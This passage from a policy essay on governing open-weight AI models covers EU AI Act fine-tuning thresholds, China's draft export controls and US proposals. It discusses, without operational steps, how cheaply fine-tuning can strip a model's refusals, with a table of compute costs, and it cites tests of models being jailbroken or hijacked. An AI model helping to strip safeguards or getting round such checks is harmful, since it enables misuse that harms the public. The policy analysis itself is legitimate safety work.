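| 9,000 harmful examples, 3 passes | 13.5 million | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1/41,000 |
| Restoring filtered knowledge with 300 million tokens of text | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1/1,850 |

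Someone would have to fine-tune this model on more than 550 billion tokens to become its provider. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the real fractions are even smaller.

A person could therefore strip the refusals from a leading open model and upload the result for everyone without becoming a provider under the guidelines. The same is true of a customer who strips the refusals through a hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* warns that current governance frameworks are not equipped for safeguards that fine-tuning can remove, and that warning applies to this rule.

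The threshold makes more sense as protection for ordinary businesses. Without something like it, the poison-control firm would have to do an AI developer's paperwork because it had taught a model to answer 2,000 questions. The threshold is also a reasonable test of whether someone has made a model much more capable, which usually takes a lot of computing, but a poor test of whether they have made it less safe. The EU could add a separate rule for anyone who knowingly publishes a version without safeguards, however much computing they used. That might deter companies and well-known developers, though an anonymous uploader would be hard to catch.

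The original provider remains responsible for assessing its own model's risks. For an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a serious assessment would have to include what happens when people remove the model's refusals. This duty is the Act's most useful provision for open release because it falls on a known company before the weights are released.

The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold as technology improves. It can revise the one-third test more easily, because that test is only guidance, which does not bind the courts. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 were mainly about delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI and did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

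### China's draft export controls

China matters more to open release than any other country because its companies publish most of the leading open models. Webster points out that a Chinese regulation on generative AI already commits the state to give development and security equal weight, so its support for open models was always conditional. In October 2026, two months after he wrote, China drafted export controls of its own.

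The effect on open weights depends largely on whether the final rules treat publication as an export. If uploading weights to a public site requires a licence, the Chinese government could decide case by case which models the rest of the world gets. If the rules exempt published technology, as American law does, a company could avoid them by publishing its weights. Rules limited to weights might also not cover hosted services, in which case a foreign customer could still fine-tune a Chinese model on Chinese servers.

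Taken together, the rules leave a large gap around fine-tuning:

| Rule | Does it cover hosted fine-tuning? | Does it cover publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (lifted) | It would have, for foreign customers | Doubtful, because export law normally exempts published technology |
| US controls on weights, 2025 (never enforced, now rescinded) | No, if the customer never receives the weights | No |
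| US chip rule, November 2026 | Only for enormous jobs | No, though it may delay future models |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Reports mention only review before launch, not versions that customers train later | Reportedly not |
| EU AI Act: original developer | Yes, as one of the risks of a model above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| EU AI Act: whoever fine-tunes the model | Only above one-third of the original computing | Only above one-third of the original computing |
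| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Depends on whether they reach services | Depends on whether publication counts as export |

The American rules focus on companies that keep their model weights private, because those companies are the easiest to regulate. A developer could have avoided the June order or the August framework by publishing its model, whereas a DNA supplier cannot avoid screening by giving the DNA away.

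### Proposals for open weights

Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently powerful model, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. The testing would cover hosted and open models alike, so developers would have no reason to publish weights to avoid review. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, finds the company's worries about cyberattacks credible but objects that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. It wants regulation to depend on capability and on controls that governments can enforce. Mandatory testing could meet that standard if a public body did the testing, small developers paid little or nothing, and the threshold was high enough to exempt most models.

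The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, would rather encourage open release. According to its *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), the leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a guarantee that antitrust law will not punish them for cooperating against threats such as theft and distillation. The think tank would grant it on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

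The proposal would give businesses an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, and competition between the firms hosting the models would keep prices down. It would also put independent testing before open release, a step the August framework reportedly lacks. The proposal covers publishing but not hosted fine-tuning.

A release schedule is hard to combine with a safety test. If a company loses its antitrust protection whenever a model fails, the company and the evaluator will both be under pressure to pass it. But if the company keeps its protection after a failure, it might never publish anything useful. Congress could reduce this problem by letting a company substitute an older or weaker model for one that fails. The evaluator would also have to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or a pass would show very little about the model's safety after release.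 Antitrust protection also carries the risk that antitrust law exists to prevent, that rivals who cooperate on one thing may start cooperating on others, such as prices.

The Manhattan Institute also cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. This gives an honest business good reason to prefer an American model, since customers or a malicious web page might try to manipulate the model it uses. But it gives little reason to expect that American models would reduce deliberate misuse, because an attacker who downloads one can retrain it to remove the safeguards. The same reservation applies to Hedlin's (2026) proposal, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority.

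On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It said that businesses in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs. The appeal is self-interested, since software companies gain from cheap models, but the benefits are real. They come from models that are already public, which no law could withdraw. Lawmakers can still decide whether a more capable future model should have to pass a test before its developer publishes it.
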